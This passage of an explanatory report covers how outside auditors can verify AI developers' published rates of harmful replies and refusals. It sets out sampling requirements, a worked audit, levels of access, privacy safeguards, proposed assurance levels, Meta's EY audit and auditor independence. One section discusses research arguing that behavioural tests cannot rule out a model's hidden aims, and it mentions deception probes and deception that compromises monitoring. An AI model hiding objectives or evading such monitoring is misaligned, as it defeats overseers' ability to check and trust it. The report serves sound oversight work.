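2. The developer preserves a complete set of records (the sampling frame), and the auditor looks for gaps, for example by comparing the number of logged conversations with server records. If records have disappeared, the rest may be unrepresentative, as the news publishers allege of the ChatGPT sample.
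3. The auditor draws the sample, because a developer could leave out embarrassing records. It is safest if the developer first hands over a numbered list of all records and the auditor then picks numbers at random.
4. The auditor tests what users get, including filters and system prompts. Anthropic's 0.01% refusal rate for Claude Fable 5 left out the filters that blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions.
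5. People label a random subset of outputs without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The subset has to include outputs that the grader passed, or its misses will stay hidden.
6. The sample contains enough bad outputs for the claimed precision. For a margin of error of 20% of the rate, reviewers need to find about 96. If the rate is 0.08%, they would have to read about 120,000 randomly chosen conversations.
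7. The auditor may publish the result whatever it is. If developers can block unfavorable reports, the public will see only favorable ones.

Testing what users get is hard because a product can change while the model stays the same, as with Claude Fable 5's filters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They also report that companies sometimes swap in weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling testers. An auditor can look for such swaps by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the public one.

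Some developers don't document that they tested the version they released. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared how eight companies tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological and chemical risks. It recorded only four of the companies as having run their final tests on the released version.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of a chatbot's 10 million conversations last month contained a harmful reply. An automated filter flags 20,000 conversations, and reviewers read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones.

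| Group | Conversations | Read | Truly bad | Estimated bad in the group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 5,400 to 6,600 |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 50 to 11,100 |

The estimated rate weights each group by its size:

(20,000 × 300/1,000 + 9,980,000 × 1/5,000) / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.08%

Uncertainty about the unflagged group alone means the estimate could range from about 0.06% to 0.17%. Reviewers read five times as many unflagged conversations as flagged ones, but each unflagged conversation they read represents about 2,000 others, so finding a single case among them changes the total substantially.

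An auditor who read only flagged conversations would report a rate of 0.06%, miss about a quarter of the bad conversations, and not know what share had been missed. Even with the 5,000 extra readings, the filter's recall could be anywhere from 35% to 99%. A flagged-only rate also depends on how the company sets its filter. If a new setting flagged only 10,000 conversations, half of them bad, the reported rate would fall from 0.06% to 0.05% without any change in the chatbot.

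Pooling the two samples would be a worse mistake, because flagged conversations make up a sixth of those the reviewers read but only 0.2% of the traffic. The reviewers found 301 bad conversations among 6,000, so pooling would give a rate of 5%, more than 60 times the estimated rate.

The reviewers' errors matter most in the unflagged group. If they misjudged the one bad conversation they found there, the estimate drops from 0.08% to 0.06%. Having a second and third person read every conversation judged bad in that group would take almost no extra work.

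Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of conversations by reading more of those on risky topics. Suppose that 200,000 of the unflagged conversations concern subjects such as self-harm or weapons, and that 0.9% of these are bad, compared with 0.002% of the other 9.78 million. The total is about 2,000 bad conversations, as before. A random sample of 5,000 would include only about 100 on risky topics. If reviewers instead read 1,500 risky conversations and 3,500 others, and weight the results by group size, the standard error (the typical error from chance) of the estimated total falls from about 2,000 conversations to about 900.

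Reviewers would probably find nothing bad among the 3,500 ordinary conversations, but by the rule of three, up to 8,400 of the 9.78 million could still be bad. To lower that limit to about 840, they would have to read 35,000 ordinary conversations and find nothing bad.

### What each level of access lets an outsider verify

An auditor with the company's logs could carry out this design, but most outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. The table shows which parts of a developer's rate an outsider can verify with each kind of access.

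| Access | Definition | Prompts | Grader | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | No | Only if published | No | Only by rerunning published prompts |
| Interface without filters | No | Only if published | No | The same, for the model alone |
| Queries that the developer runs on its logs | Yes, if the query spells it out | Totals by topic | Only on planted test cases | Only if the developer runs them honestly |
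| De-identified logs with the grader's verdicts | Yes | Yes, apart from redacted details | Yes, by relabeling a sample | Yes, for the records supplied |
| Full internal access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a search for missing records |

Outsiders can measure their own rate through the public interface, as the European broadcasters did when they tested chatbots on the news. If their rate differs from the developer's, they can't tell whether the prompts, the grader or the model caused the difference. Access without filters helps them separate the model's behavior from the product's. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra, asks developers for two versions, one as close as possible to the version users will get and one without safety filters or safety training.

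When a developer runs a search that an outsider wrote, the outsider gets back only totals. The outsider can plant a few known bad conversations in the logs to see whether the search counts them. This would expose a faulty search, but a dishonest developer could still change the totals.

Full internal access would allow the most thorough check. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU rule would let regulators inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, and would give them every level of access that the company's employees have. For checking a rate, employee-level access matters more than the weights, because a rate is a count of records and the weights don't contain any. Brundage and colleagues call access to logs, documents and source code "outside-the-box" access and report that outsiders rarely get it.

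### Privacy and trade secrets

Chat logs contain private details, as OpenAI argued in the New York case. Sampling reduces the intrusion because people read only 6,000 of the 10 million conversations in the worked audit. Auditors can also read them on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, where a separate "clean team" examines a rival's confidential data in an isolated digital room. Reading the originals on site could produce a more accurate count than reading redacted copies like those in the New York sample.

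A secure enclave can restrict access further. It is a sealed part of a computer chip in which an auditor's program can run on a company's data without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. Even with these measures, users may not have agreed to let an auditor read their conversations. A company could sample only from users who consent, but the rate would then describe only those users, who may discuss different things than other users do.

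An audit has to protect both the developer's trade secrets and the auditor's test prompts. A developer may not want rivals or attackers to learn how its filters work, and an auditor may not want the developer to see the prompts, because the developer could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's prompts, and suggest that auditors plant marked text to detect violations. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. However, an AI auditor with several clients could still carry what it learns from one rival to another.

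Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism, so it helps if auditors see the full version of a report and are allowed to comment on what the public version leaves out, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

### The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed that outside auditors examine a developer's whole organization. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far readers can rely on the result. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

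| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, filters on and off, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
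| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, detailed logs, any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with investment.

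An AAL-1 audit wouldn't verify a reported rate, because auditors at that level largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and can catch it choosing only favorable results. Checking a single rate should cost much less than a full AAL-2 audit. At five minutes each, the 6,000 readings in the worked example take 500 hours. Getting access to the logs would probably be harder than doing the readings.

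Even a demanding audit could leave out several rates that matter to the public. Brundage and colleagues focus on misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They don't list copyright. They mention false medical information as a harmful failure but set aside a case of invented citations in a textbook as too minor.

They also reviewed how companies reported outside assessments up to December 2025, and found the reporting "sparse and inconsistent". System cards often omitted the methods and sometimes didn't name the testers. Contracts with evaluators were usually confidential, so readers couldn't tell what the evaluators had been free to examine. The review relies partly on its authors' experience, and several of them work for organizations that sell or perform such assessments. But *Audit Cards* (2025), a separate analysis of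 evaluation reports, also found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an auditor recounted the records or just read the company's summary.

### Claims that tests of behavior can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu wrote in May 2026 that tests of behavior can't show that a model has no hidden aims, and this limit would apply even to an auditor who met all seven requirements. They do accept that such tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to put limits on its bias.

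The argument has little bearing on rates of copied text, factual errors, harmful replies or wrongful refusals. Those rates count visible outputs, and an auditor can draw the outputs from real traffic, which shows how the model behaved with users. The argument also has little bearing on attack success rates, because a successful attack shows that a weakness exists. It does apply to Astra's 0% on the honeypot test and to Anthropic's statement that it found no long-term deception, if anyone uses them as evidence about a model's aims. An auditor with Anthropic's records could verify that rule-breaking was detected in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but couldn't conclude from this that the model has no hidden objectives.

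Seth and Sankarapu argue that probabilistic evidence from tests can be enough for aviation regulators but not for AI, because physics limits how an aircraft can fail and engineers know most of the ways, while nobody has a comparable list for AI. They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as probes, which are simple programs trained to recognize deception in a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with that error rate would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive reply it caught.

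Their proposed pilot follows several of the rules for checking a rate. An independent body would set the passing scores in advance, the verifier would repeat the developer's analysis in a secure enclave, and the result would be public even if the analysis failed. They think the simpler parts would work today on models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones. But a probe could give consistent results while tracking something other than deception. If the pilot fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims from developers. Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic that deeper access will eventually provide strong assurance, though they too consider their highest level of assurance infeasible today.

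### What EY checked at Meta

Social media offers a precedent for auditing such rates. Meta regularly estimates how much of what people see on Facebook and Instagram breaks its rules. In August 2020 it announced an outside audit of these figures, and it later chose the accounting firm EY to do it (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY had full access to the necessary data and documents, and to dozens of employees.

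Meta's main figure, prevalence, is the estimated number of views of violating content divided by all views. For hate speech on Facebook, it was 0.02% to 0.03% in the last quarter of 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) explains that Meta takes a sample of views and has at least two people label each one, and a third person settles disagreements. For rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit, "at most 0.05%". AI developers could also publish an upper limit instead of reporting a rate of zero. Meta admits that its samples don't cover every language or every part of its services.

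EY concluded that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that Meta had calculated the figures according to its own stated criteria. Meta (2022) reports that the controls included computing the metrics at least twice by separate methods and investigating any difference above 0.1%. This kind of check would catch lost data, programming errors and misplaced decimal points.

EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules, on how Meta identified and labeled violations, or on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling and its reviewers. If those reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample, the true prevalence would have been 0.04% to 0.06%, and EY's conclusion could have stayed the same. EY warned that different but acceptable methods can give materially different results.

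A similar audit of OpenAI's 4.8% rate of replies with a major error would confirm that OpenAI had added up its grader's verdicts correctly, but not whether the verdicts were right. Before hiring EY, Meta had asked a group of outside academics whether its metrics were meaningful as well as accurate (Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019)). An auditor of AI error rates would need to check both, because the choice of definition and grader can change a rate far more than an arithmetic mistake would.

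The Meta audit was also slow. Meta published EY's results, which covered a single quarter's figures, in May 2022, 21 months after announcing the audit. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5. An audit that took as long as Meta's would describe a model few people still used, unless the developer and auditor agreed on access and methods before the release.

### Who pays, who picks the scope and who can block publication

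Developers usually choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before its accounting fraud came to light. They want AI auditors to avoid consulting for the companies they audit and to avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% to 15% of a firm's revenue. With so few frontier developers, AI auditors may find it hard to avoid such dependence.

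Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An auditor would then depend less on any one company, but the industry would still be paying.

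The choice of scope can matter as much as the funding. A company that decides what an auditor checks can pick a rate it already knows to be sound, and can submit only the product with the fewest bad outputs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own metrics and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims "where appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the developers.

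Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a requirement to use one, but the gap is real, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Evaluators' rights to publish their findings vary. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, though it didn't. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to let others replicate their work where feasible.

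Suppose auditors check 100 rates, half of them wrong. They catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones, never reject a correct one, and the companies block every unfavorable report. The public then sees only the 60 favorable reports. Ten of those are mistaken, so a favorable report is still evidence that a rate is correct, but the public doesn't know that 40 other rates failed their audits. Companies could prevent this by announcing each audit's scope and due date before it starts, so that the public would notice a missing report. The White House pledges specify when each company should have an auditor, but not when to expect a report.
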